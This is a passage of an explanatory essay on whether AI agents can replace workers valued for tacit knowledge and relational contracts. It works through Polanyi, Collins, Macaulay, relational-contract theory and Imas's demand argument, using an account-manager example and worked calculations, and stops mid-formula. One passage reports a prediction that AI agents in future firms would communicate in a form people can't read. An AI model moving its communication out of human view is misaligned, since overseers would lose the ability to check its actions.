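# Can AI Agents Replace Workers Valued for Their Relationships and Tacit Knowledge?

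## What tacit knowledge and relational contracts are

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. A relational contract is an unwritten agreement that both sides keep because they value the future of the relationship, not because a court would enforce it. Philosophers, sociologists and economists developed both ideas long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools and dealing with people or other software. The two ideas matter for such agents because many people earn their living from tacit knowledge and relational contracts.

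The formal duties of an account manager at a company that sells bearings and seals to factories might be to quote prices, take orders and chase late deliveries. Software could do much of that, but her employer pays her for other reasons. When a plant engineer describes a noise over the phone, she can often tell that he is about to order the wrong part, though she couldn't say what in his description told her so. Her clients trust her to find them stock in a shortage, and her warehouse colleagues trust her when she says an order is urgent. Some of her clients would also miss dealing with a person.

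Her one salary pays for at least three separate things: what she knows but cannot write down, what others trust her to do, and the fact that she is human. A machine that could spot a wrong order as well as she does would not necessarily have the warehouse's trust, and even with that trust it would not be human.

### Knowledge that stays unspoken

The classic statement of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains how this is possible. People can say what they are attending to, but they are vague about, or quite ignorant of, what they are only relying on. A cyclist, for example, attends to the road and relies on small muscular corrections to stay upright. Turning one's attention to the parts also tends to spoil the whole.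 If someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, the word loses its meaning.

Recognition works the same way in Polanyi's account. British police of the time had witnesses pick the closest eyes, lips and chin from a file of 550 facial features, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

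Tacit knowledge can pass from one person to another without being put into words. Polanyi made this point in answer to the objection that people who teach a skill must be able to tell what they know. He argued that teaching succeeds only because the pupil discovers what the teacher could not say. A medical student, for example, learns the symptoms from a textbook but learns to diagnose at the bedside. The account manager could probably train a junior by having him listen to her calls for a year, but she could not do it with a memo.

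Polanyi gave a single explanation for why knowledge stays unspoken. The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, thinks there are several reasons. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts tacit knowledge by those reasons.

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. In a later reply to reviewers, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, called it tacit "for no deep reason": somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. The account manager knows that one client shuts its plant in the last week of July, and nobody has ever asked her. (The word has nothing to do with relational contracts.)
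- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. She may judge a worn bearing by turning it in her fingers. Collins holds that science could in principle spell this out, even if she never could.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person has it by sharing in the group's life. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baking, but the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable rests on the customs of the people who eat it. The account manager has the same sort of feel for how late a delivery can be before the client takes it as an insult.

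Collins treats only collective tacit knowledge as a hard limit. He says nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", because nobody has a scientific explanation of social life, though he adds that some genius may produce one tomorrow. He also warns that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to anyone trying to learn them. An employer may therefore struggle to tell whether the only person who can handle an account has knowledge that can't be made explicit, or whether no one has asked her to explain it.

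Some of what she knows is not tacit in any of these senses. The economist Friedrich Hayek, arguing against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), called it "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty and the estate agent who lives off temporary opportunities. Anyone could put such a fact into a sentence, but there are thousands of them, spread across thousands of people, and many are stale by the next day. Statistics do not help much, since compiling them means lumping together items whose differences may be crucial to the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make decisions of this sort. He also noticed that such knowledge is useful only if its holder makes the decision or actively cooperates in it, which gives the holder some bargaining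 power even when the knowledge is easy to state.

For most of the history of computing, programs could only carry out rules that somebody had written down, so nobody could program a skill they couldn't describe. The labour economist David Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox. A child can learn to ride a bicycle by trial and error, but for a robot to ride one, a programmer had to specify every step, branch and exception. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) uses the paradox to explain who gained from computers and who lost. Machines took over clerical and production work because it followed rules. Managers, doctors and lawyers exercised judgement on one-off cases, and computers made them more productive by giving them information faster.

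Autor thinks AI has reversed this. It learns from examples, and he calls it "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". If he is right, the paradox limited only machines built on written rules. AI also changes what is needed for codification, which means turning know-how into a form that people or machines can store and copy, such as a manual, a dataset or the weights of a model (the numbers inside it that training adjusts). To write a manual, someone has to put the know-how into words, but a dataset requires only a record of someone doing the task well. There may be no such record of the account manager's telephone calls.

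### Agreements that no court enforces

Research on the kind of trust that clients place in her began with people very like her. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), a study of how businesses use contract law, the law professor Stewart Macaulay reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and many made machinery. He warned that the sample might well be biased. Large and unusual deals did get careful contracts; the one for the sale of the Empire State Building ran to 400 pages. In everyday trade, a buyer would send an order form with one set of terms on the back, the seller would return an acknowledgement with a contradictory set, and both would file the papers unread. One manufacturer of packaging checked its orders from a few days in each of four years and found that in 60 to 75 per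 cent of them the parties had not agreed on terms or had not formed a contract at all.

People also didn't turn to the law when something went wrong. Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller the profit the seller would have made. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept those terms.

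Macaulay argued that businesses had other reasons to keep their commitments. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about suppliers who let them down. Personal ties underpinned these incentives. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years, trading news of shortages and price rises for good treatment. Some businessmen thought a detailed contract did harm, because it signalled distrust and the other side would then do only what it strictly required. Large industrial buyers still seem to work somewhat like this. Bernstein's *Private Ordering, Social Capital, and Network Governance in Procurement Contracts* describes their agreements with suppliers as contracts in name that function mainly as private arrangements outside the legal system.

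Economists, rather than Macaulay, built a theory of why such understandings hold, and they borrowed the name "relational contract" from legal scholarship. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". They can cover promises that a court could not enforce, because a court can enforce only terms that the parties spelled out beforehand and that an outsider can check afterwards. "Look after us if supplies run short" meets neither condition, yet the client and the account manager both know whether she did. Since no outsider can enforce the agreement, each side must find it worth keeping.

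Such agreements also exist within firms, as promises about bonuses and promotion. The account manager therefore has relational contracts with both her clients and her employer.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Suppose that bearings are scarce. The account manager has promised a pallet to an old client at the usual price, by telephone, with nothing in writing. Another buyer offers far more for it. Whether her firm keeps its word, if it cares only about money, depends on three quantities:

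- *g* is the one-time gain from breaking the promise.
- *v* is the yearly value of the relationship above the firm's outside option, which is what it would get if it left the relationship.
- *δ* (delta) is the weight the firm gives to next year. If *δ* is 0.95, a dollar next year counts for as much as 95 cents now.

Assume that a client who has been let down leaves for good. Breaking the promise then costs the firm *v* next year, *v* the year after, and so on for ever. Each further year gets multiplied by *δ* once more, so the loss in today's terms is

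*v* × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = *v* × *δ*/(1−*δ*).

(To see why, call the sum in brackets *S*. Multiplying it by *δ* removes the first term, so *δS* = *S* − *δ*, which gives *S* = *δ*/(1−*δ*).) The promise holds if

*g* ≤ *v* × *δ*/(1−*δ*).

Suppose the rival buyer's offer is worth an extra 100, the relationship is worth 10 a year more than the alternative (*v* = 10), and *δ* is 0.95. Then *δ*/(1−*δ*) is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the future of the relationship is worth 19 × 10, or 190. Because 190 is more than 100, the firm delivers the bearings to its old client. It would keep its promise as long as *v* stayed above about 5.3.

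Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, derive the same condition from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two parties repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In that model, *g* is the payoff from cheating once minus the payoff from cooperating, and *v* is the yearly payoff from cooperating minus the yearly payoff once trust has collapsed. Baker and colleagues write the *δ*/(1−*δ*) in the formula above as 1/*r*, an equal quantity, where *r* is the interest rate.

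The weight *δ* must reflect both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. If there is a one in ten chance each year that she or her counterpart changes jobs and the understanding ends with the move, the effective *δ* drops to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The same *v* of 10 is then worth about 59, so the firm sells to the rival. Long tenures like those of Macaulay's salesmen therefore helped sustain such understandings. The yearly value *v* shrinks whenever the outside option improves, which is how a cheap AI alternative would affect the calculation.

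The client has temptations too, such as refusing to pay. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that one can compare the two sides' combined future gain with their combined temptation, since a side with much to gain can pay the other to stay honest. He also stresses that a supplier who expects no future profit has no reason to behave well today, so no promise would hold if new competitors could drive all profit to zero. Something has to keep *v* above zero, perhaps equipment that suits only this client, what the two sides have learned about each other, or other firms' suspicion of anyone whose last partnership ended without a good reason.

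Researchers usually cannot measure the temptation to break a relational contract, because a temptation that people resist leaves no trace in the accounts. Kenyan roses are an exception. Growers can sell through an auction in the Netherlands, which inspects the flowers and guarantees payment, or directly to foreign buyers on a long-term understanding. A grower who has promised roses to a buyer could always send them to the auction instead, so the auction price shows how large the temptation is. The price peaks around Valentine's Day, at about 40 per cent above that of an average week. If a grower still delivers to the buyer that week, the relationship must be worth at least what the promised roses would have fetched at auction. From this, Macchiavello and Morjaria put the value of the average relationship at 384 per cent of its weekly turnover, or nearly four weeks of trade, which they consider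 large. They also conclude that many useful relationships probably never form, because they would not be valuable enough to withstand the temptation.

A promise that passes the test can still fail. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more often when the condition holds, but much less than the theory predicts. If each side expects the other to cheat, it makes sense for both to cheat, however valuable cooperation would have been. The formula also assumes that both sides know what they have promised. "Look after us in a shortage" might mean first call on the stock, a fair share of it, or just a phone call to warn them. Working out which is meant is a large part of an account manager's job, and the formula leaves this out.

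The same calculation applies to the promises between her and her employer, but it also matters who owns the asset she works with, which is central to Baker and colleagues' model. If the firm owns it, the firm can take what she produces and then refuse to pay the bonus it promised. If she owns it, she has some recourse because the firm must still buy her output, but she also has a reason to spend effort making that output attractive to other buyers, just to bargain better. If the asset is a list of clients, this describes fairly well the difference between an employee and an independent sales agent who could take her clients elsewhere.

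### What holds a client in place

Clients often stay with a supplier for years, but that alone is weak evidence of trust, because they may only be avoiding switching costs. These are all the disadvantages of changing provider, including the money and time it takes, the risk, and the loss of the old provider's knowledge of the client. Macaulay mentions the "costs and delays" of turning to a new supplier as one reason buyers put up with the old one.

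The client pays a switching cost once, while the yearly value *v* recurs. If a client would have to spend 40 next year on testing a new supplier's bearings, leaving costs it an extra 0.95 × 40 = 38 in today's terms, whereas a yearly advantage of 10 is worth 190. Part of the switching cost may also come from what the account manager knows. If she is the one who remembers which seals failed in 2019, the client loses that knowledge whether it leaves the firm or she does.

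A client may also be loyal to her or to her firm, or may simply want to deal with a human being and not much mind which one. All of these look the same from outside as long as she stays in her job. The differences appear when something changes, as in the table, which assumes that every replacement is as competent as she is.

| What holds the client | She moves to a rival firm | Her firm gives the account to another person | Her firm gives the account to an AI agent |
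| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching costs only | Stays, unless the rival's offer covers the cost | Stays | Stays |
| Loyalty to her | Follows her | Has lost its reason to stay | Has lost its reason to stay |
| Loyalty to the firm | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Preference for any human | Stays if a person takes over | Stays | Looks for a supplier with people |

Real clients will mix these reasons. A client that follows her to a rival may be loyal, or it may have worked out that she took her knowledge of its history with her and that staying would now cost more than leaving.

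## The case that these jobs will stay human

People who expect work like the account manager's to stay human have two independent reasons. The first is that AI agents can't do the job, because some of the know-how it takes is never recorded anywhere they could learn it. The second is that some buyers want a person to do the job and would pay for one even if a machine did it equally well. Only the second reason would still apply if AI became as capable as any person.

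### Know-how that never reaches the record

In a 2014 study, Harry Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them remarked that the author knew how to write a scientific paper. They ignored it anyway, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, something about the style seemed wrong, and physicists had already lost interest in that kind of attack on relativity.

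Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another, over years, in small groups that outsiders can't easily join. A language model learns from text and doesn't take part in those conversations. It might still reach the same verdict on this paper by counting citations. But a rule that relies on what is already common in print would also reject every radical new idea, and physicists will consider some wild ideas if they respect the person proposing them.

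Much of this know-how eventually gets written down, but by then, on Collins and Thorne's account, a living science will have picked up new habits that nobody has explained yet. Among Collins's laser builders, those who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, though some had no idea why. This kept one connecting lead short, which turned out to be what mattered, and the explanation later reached print. Account managers would pick up new habits too, so an agent trained on last year's files would miss the most recent ones.

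In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also gave 20 language models a modified version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and two hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap, and swapping doubles the chance of winning the car. In the modified version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised swapping. The ten people whose answers the researchers kept all considered that a survivor might rather have the goat.

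This is weak evidence about today's AI agents, because it rests on one prompt and ten people, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Collins and Thorne expected later models to get the puzzle right, and said in advance that this would only show that people had written the answer down. Their point about access to conversation is stronger, because it does not depend on how any model scored. But it may apply less to offices than to physics, because they count emails and texts between people who already know each other as a continuation of talk, and a company's servers hold years of those.

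Collins has become less sure that the limit will last. His 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, in a passage quoted on the website Conversational Leadership, said that incremental progress on current techniques would never fully embed a computer in human society. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes what embedding one would take, though it is mainly about how a machine could learn to tell truth from falsehood. Collins's answer was that a family would have to bring the machine up. It would learn from speech and objects before it was exposed to the internet, because a child's world is small and consistent, while the internet offers every opinion at once. He wrote that the abilities this requires "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology". By 2026 he and Thorne could imagine placing a model among the physicists to learn from their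 talk, as Collins had done for 45 years. They thought the model, like Collins, would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, an essay published by British Progress, the economist Pedro Serôdio finds a similar limit in industry. He separates know-how that nobody has written down because it isn't worth the effort from know-how that resists being written down. His most telling example is from chipmaking. When TSMC or Intel moves a process to a new plant with identical machines and written procedures, the proportion of chips that work can start out tens of percentage points lower. Serôdio attributes the gap to what experienced engineers have learned to notice, such as a pattern of defects across a wafer that points to a source of contamination.

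Some of his other examples support him less well. Only two monks at a time know the full recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, but either could write it down, so it is a secret rather than tacit knowledge. He also grants that statistical systems can sometimes learn from data what a cardiologist hears in a heart murmur, even though the cardiologist can't reduce it to rules.

Serôdio thinks AI may progress unevenly, though he does not rule out that it could acquire the skills it still lacks. An AI system might write code better than any human and still not recognize a bad time to give a busy manager bad news. He thinks developers would have to work on such gaps deliberately and bear the cost, because all-round competence has not come automatically so far.

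Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that AI can't use tacit knowledge until someone puts it into words. Its evidence is a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes meant to help people into work, such as training courses and wage subsidies. The trials' 668 estimates of impact varied enormously, and their average could not be distinguished from zero. Differences in design and context explained about 30 per cent of the variation. The article suggests that part of the rest reflects the skill of the people who ran the programmes.

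It may, but the figures can't show it, because measurement error and unrecorded differences between programmes would leave the same unexplained remainder, a possibility the article raises. The requirement is also too strict if, as Autor holds, AI can pick up tacit knowledge from examples. The article allows that someone may find a way to "tokenize" intuition, that is, turn it into data that a model can train on.

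AI systems have so far lacked what each of these conditions describes, but none of the writers gives a reason why they must always lack it. If AI becomes as capable as any person, it could learn a trade the way people do, by joining those who practise it. At the bearings company, an AI agent would start like a gifted new recruit, and the account manager would keep her lead until the agent had learned her accounts. After that, the supply argument would no longer be a reason to keep her.

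### Buyers who want a person

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas supposes that machines can replicate what people produce, a premise that proponents of the supply argument dispute. He calls this "a big if" and asks which jobs would survive. He answers that they would be in what he calls the relational sector, which consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hotel staff, as well as artists and tailors.

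1. AI automates the production of commodities, meaning things that people buy without caring who made them, and their prices fall.
2. The same money now buys more, so real incomes rise.
3. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things in which the human is part of the value.
4. Those things need people by definition, so employment follows the spending.

Farming is the precedent. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 per cent do. People can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things, and jobs moved to the industries that provided them.

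The third step depends on income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 per cent and prices stay the same. Imagine a household with an income of $50,000 that spends $40,000 on commodities and $10,000 on relational services. Let the elasticity for relational services be 1.5. If the household's income quadruples, its spending on them grows by a factor of 4^1.5, or 8, to $80,000. That is 40 per cent of the new income of $200,000, up from 20 per cent. Spending on commodities triples to $120,000, yet its share drops from 80 to 60 per cent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the relational share would have stayed at 20 per cent, and with anything lower it would have shrunk. (An elasticity of 1.5 can't last for ever. At 25 times the original income, the household would be spending everything it had on relational services.)

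A better-known theory, the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", also predicts that labour-intensive services will take up more of the economy. A barber cuts no more hair in an hour than barbers did two generations ago, but his pay has to keep up with what he could earn in a more productive trade, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. That can raise the share of spending on services even if getting richer doesn't change what people want. Suppose a household spends $40,000 on commodities and $10,000 on services, and always buys the two in the same proportions. If the price of commodities halves and the price of services stays the same, the same basket costs $30,000. The household can now buy five-thirds of that basket with its $50,000, and the share it spends on services rises from 20 to 33 per cent purely because of prices.

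Suppose instead that all prices fall to a quarter of their original level, perhaps because AI has taken over everything in a service except the human part. The price of services relative to commodities stays the same, so Baumol's mechanism has no effect. But the household is four times as rich in real terms, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the relational share still doubles to 40 per cent. Imas regards this income effect as the main force, with Baumol's mechanism adding to it. Baumol's mechanism also requires that the service be hard to automate. If a robot could cut hair well and cheaply, the mechanism would no longer apply to haircuts unless customers insisted on a human barber.

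### How good the evidence for the demand argument is

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tested the two forces on household data from the United States and India and on postwar records from 39 countries. They found that income effects account for most of the movement between sectors. Imas, citing the version they published in 2021, puts the share at more than 75 per cent. However, the sectors are very broad, covering agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include both therapy and insurance claims processing, and few people are likely to care whether a human processes their claim.

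Data on individual households are somewhat better evidence. In a US government survey for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and Imas reports much larger ratios for eating out, entertainment and education. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) used data on all consumer spending and found that richer households devote a larger share of their spending to goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. This doesn't prove that the buyers wanted a human, because something can take a lot of labour simply because no machine does it cheaply yet.

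Hubmer also found that improving equipment had the opposite effect by displacing labour, and the share of US income that goes to workers has declined since about 1980. Imas accepts that labour's share of the whole economy may shrink, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. The categories he counts as relational already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He limits the claim to rich countries because it assumes rising incomes, which poorer countries that rely on making commodities for export may not have.

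There is some evidence that jobs follow the spending of richer households. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* uses an economic model to estimate how much changes in household income shifted demand towards the sectors that richer people favour, which employ many high-skilled and many low-skilled workers. In the model, this shift accounts for 26 per cent of the rise in the high-skilled share of hours worked between 1980 and 2016, and 51 per cent of the rise in the low-skilled share. However, machines could not do most of that work during this period.

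Imas uses experiments to explain why people would want a human at all. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) found that people offered more for a good when others were barred from getting it. Imas reports that offers roughly doubled, although the product was identical, chance decided who was left out, and participants were anonymous, so nobody could show off. He argues that this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with others, so it should keep growing with income. He and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21 per cent to the value of one made with AI.

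The result may be less reliable than it looks. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that for AI-made prints it made no difference whether there was one copy or 500, which does not match the 21 per cent in his essay. A liking for rare objects is also quite different from what a patient wants from a nurse. In the interview he emphasised the wish for empathy and connection more, which may be a better explanation for care work, but the exclusion experiments did not measure it.

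Imas also said in that interview that his argument works only if replacing the human makes the result worth less to the buyer. That wasn't true of horses, which lost their jobs because people cared only about getting from place to place. If it doesn't hold for enough human jobs, he said, "this story doesn't work anymore". There are no data yet to settle whether it does. Someone would have to ask buyers what they would pay for a service with no human in it, and then for the same service with a human doing one particular task. A doctor's job might turn out to be relational even if the doctor only delivered the diagnosis and comforted the patient, and AI did everything else.

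The factories that buy bearings from the account manager might well pay very little extra to deal with a person if they could get the same bearings, equally good advice and equally reliable delivery without one. Nearly all of Imas's examples are services that people buy for themselves, and his mechanism depends on households getting richer. A purchasing agent spends an employer's money, and a business has no reason to spend more on human contact as its profits grow. Even if her clients enjoy her calls, their finance departments have to approve the price.

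Where buyers want a human, the demand argument holds even if AI becomes as capable as any person. It predicts that people will keep earning a living wherever buyers would value the same work less if a machine did it. The argument could still fail if people grow used to AI therapists, for example, or if, as the economist Philip Trammell has replied to Imas, a stream of new automated products absorbs the extra income. And even if it holds, it implies only that some work will stay human, which might not include the account manager's.

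### What it would be like to live by relationships

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier fears that the forecast is right. She looks at societies where people gained standing more through connections than through work, and doesn't much like what she finds. At the court of Louis XIV, the duc de Saint-Simon had every material comfort and spent much of his life disputing matters such as which magistrates could keep their hats on in front of dukes. The sociologist Susan Ostrander studied rich women in an American city in the 1980s who sat on charity boards and raised money from people they already knew. One said her satisfaction came from the "illusion of being useful".

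Poorer communities could be just as confining. In the Italian-American West End of Boston in the 1950s, people had jobs but cared far more about their relatives and old friends. It was a warm community, but boys could be bullied for doing well at school. When the city planned to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents failed to organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead. Collier thinks that in groups like these, where people's dignity comes from belonging, they watch one another closely and keep outsiders out. A job lets people earn respect through their work rather than their connections.

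Her examples fit a world without work better than the one Imas describes. None of these people were paid to keep strangers company, and a nurse in the relational sector could still take pride in being good at nursing. The worry applies more to jobs that people get through connections, or whose value lies in being exclusive. Imas's own research gives some grounds for it. He and Madarász write that the desire to have what others can't have may also motivate social stratification and discrimination, and he expects the same desire to sustain demand for paid human work.

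## The case that the barrier is only a delay

People who expect AI agents to take over work like the account manager's can accept most of what Collins and Serôdio say about today's systems without expecting it to stay true. AI could learn her know-how from examples, cheap alternatives could undo the promises she keeps, and new firms could grow without her clients. There are also economic reasons to doubt that a preference for human service will be worth much in the long run.

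### Copying a skill that nobody can explain

Developers can train a model on a task by showing it many examples with the right answers and adjusting its weights until its own answers come close to those. Nobody has to explain what makes an answer right. To learn to catch wrong orders, a model would need recordings of engineers describing their machines, with a note of which part eventually fixed each machine.

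Her firm may have no such recordings, but it could start making them tomorrow. It could use many of the parts clients return to identify earlier orders that were mistakes. If this argument is right, missing records delay automation only until someone collects them, though that might take years for rare faults.

When a machine learns a tacit skill, the skill is still hard to put into words, so *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Rock and Talamàs, 2026) calls it "tacit machine knowledge". People acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside someone more experienced, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes the expert's time as the resulting bottleneck. But once a model has been trained, a firm can run as many copies as it has computing power for.

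In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) model what happens to jobs when that bottleneck disappears. Each person in the model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve on her own. Each job involves one problem, whose difficulty nobody knows beforehand. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, the "solver". The solver's knowledge is tacit in the sense that she can't write out instructions in advance. She has to hear each problem, which takes up her time whether or not she knows the answer.

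Suppose the account manager can solve 90 per cent of problems and has five juniors who can each solve 60 per cent. Answering a question takes her half as long as doing a job herself. The juniors get stuck on two jobs out of five, so answering their questions takes all her time. Together they complete 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 jobs. If all six worked alone, they would complete 5 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9.

In the model, AI is a technology that turns computing power into agents. The agents all have the same knowledge and can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. People move from routine work into solving problems if the agents have about as much knowledge as the juniors did before AI, while some solvers move down into routine work if the agents' knowledge is closer to what the solvers had.

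Anyone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's loses, because her pay drops to the price of renting an agent. An agent that solves 60 per cent of problems completes 0.6 jobs on its own, so competition between firms sets its rent at 0.6, and a junior at that level now earns 0.6 as well. The account manager does better because she can supervise five agents instead of five juniors and earn 5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.5, rather than the 0.9 she would earn alone. In the main version of the model, the most knowledgeable people always gain, but they lose too if AI can solve every problem.

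By contrast, if AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people benefit most, because AI helps them without competing for their work. But the economy produces less in total than it would if AI could do jobs by itself.

In this model, tacit knowledge protects only people who know more than the AI does, and there will be fewer of them as AI improves. But Ide and Talamàs assume that AI can acquire this knowledge, and they use the model to work out what would follow. They also limit it to cognitive work, leaving manual skills that nobody can codify to AI-powered robots that may come later. Judging a worn bearing by turning it by hand would be one of those skills.

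The more important assumption for the account manager, stated in a footnote, is that workers only carry out jobs. The model leaves out where those jobs come from, but much of her value is that clients call her in the first place. The model also rules out unemployment by assuming there is more work than people and agents together can do. In an extension without that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

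Learning from examples also requires a record of the outcomes. A returned part leaves one, but a client who is offended by a late delivery and quietly takes its next order elsewhere may leave almost none.

### How a cheap alternative breaks a promise

AI could also weaken her clients' trust in her promises without learning any part of her job. In the earlier example, a rival buyer offered an extra 100 for a pallet of scarce bearings, and her firm turned it down because its future business with an old client was worth 19 × 10 = 190.

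Suppose that the yearly advantage *v* was 10 because the old client brought in 30 a year and the firm's next best use of the same stock and effort would have brought in 20. If AI agents that can find a buyer for any pallet within minutes raise the second figure to 26, *v* falls to 4 and the future of the relationship is worth only 19 × 4 = 76. Because that is less than 100, the firm sells to the rival. The old client is still the better customer by 4 a year, but a client who foresees this will stop relying on the promise. Similarly, a client has less to lose by leaving its bills unpaid if it could get nearly as good a service from an AI-run supplier.

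Baker and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for promises between a firm and its employees. Even a mediocre market can prevent a better relationship from forming if the parties are impatient enough, because either side could fall back on the market after breaking its word. If the relationship is only slightly better than the market, the future gain from keeping a promise is too small to outweigh the temptation to cheat.

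*Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2021) provides some field evidence. It reports that an additional competing mill increased farmers' temptation to break their informal agreements with mills and reduced the mills' profits. Farmers supplied less coffee to mills overall and ended up worse off, even though they had one more buyer to choose from.

AI may also damage promises by making it harder to see who has kept them. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the job market for people who work for an academic before starting a doctorate. The academic rewards effort, but AI makes the work a poor guide to the effort behind it, a problem the paper calls "effort laundering". In the model, the academic responds by setting tasks that AI can't do. The account manager's employer would have a similar problem if it had promised her a bonus for looking after clients and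 could no longer tell how much of that she did herself.

All this assumes AI improves the alternatives more than it improves the relationship. If it added 6 a year to both, the old client would bring in 36 and the next best option 26, so *v* would still be 10 and the promise would hold. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) studied firms that pay workers partly by a measurable result and partly by a bonus that depends on the manager's judgement. They found that a better measure can make the promise of a bonus either less or more credible. When the measure is nearly perfect, the firm loses little if workers stop trusting its judgement, so it can't credibly promise the bonus. But in some circumstances, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more reason to keep its word.

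The calculation also holds the temptation fixed at 100. A rival would offer that much only in a shortage. If AI made bearings easier to find, both the temptation and the need for the promise would shrink.

### Waiting for old relationships to end

A new supplier that uses AI agents for nearly everything could sell to newly opened factories that have no regular supplier, and wait for the account manager's client relationships to end rather than try to break them. People retire, plants close and companies merge. If one relationship in ten ends each year, fewer than half will be left after seven years and about 12 per cent after 20, even if no client leaves out of disloyalty. If one in 20 ends each year, it takes 14 years to lose half of them. Meanwhile, the remaining clients have the option of buying from the newcomer, which can weaken their relationships with existing suppliers even if the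 newcomer hasn't tried to win them over.

A firm like this might also be hard for existing companies to imitate. In his conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel predicted that companies would organise whole production processes around AI labour. The agents would work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people can't read. Including a person in such a process would be slow and risky, even if that person had something to contribute.

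Trammell agreed, and connected this to one reason firms still keep people today. If AI can do nine-tenths of a job but does it less well than a person, one weak part can spoil the whole product, so the firm may leave the entire job to the person. Once AI is better than the person, the tenth still done by a human becomes the weak part. An established firm would have to rebuild its jobs and software to benefit, whereas a new firm could be set up that way from the start.

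Imas pointed out that people also hire a lawyer so that someone will take responsibility for the work, and that licensing rules keep humans in some jobs whether or not clients care. Trammell thought such rules were temporary, because more efficient arrangements tend to displace less efficient ones. He gave no timescale, and the rules could easily last longer than a worker's career.

The argument assumes that clients won't replace one human relationship with another. When a purchasing agent retires, the account manager can get to know the new one. It also assumes that established firms won't act to keep their clients. Ghani and Reed (2021), in *Relationships on the Rocks*, studied ice retailers who used to give loyal fishing firms priority when ice was scarce, much as the account manager does for loyal buyers of bearings. When more competition among manufacturers ended the scarcity, regular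 trade lapsed, which fits the argument from cheap alternatives. But the retailers then won back their loyal buyers by offering them more trade credit, which made it harder for new retailers to enter the market.

A newcomer would also lack the recordings and order histories from which an AI agent could learn the account manager's know-how. Her own firm already has some of these records, so it could be the company that eventually replaces her with an agent.

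### Whether a taste for human service is enough

Even if the other arguments succeed, buyers might still want a person, as Imas expects in his relational sector. Trammell considers this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), asking what will happen to labour's share of all income, which Patel puts at about 60 per cent today.

Trammell begins by showing that a mild preference for human work could be enough to keep the share high. He supposes that people's satisfaction is

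*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

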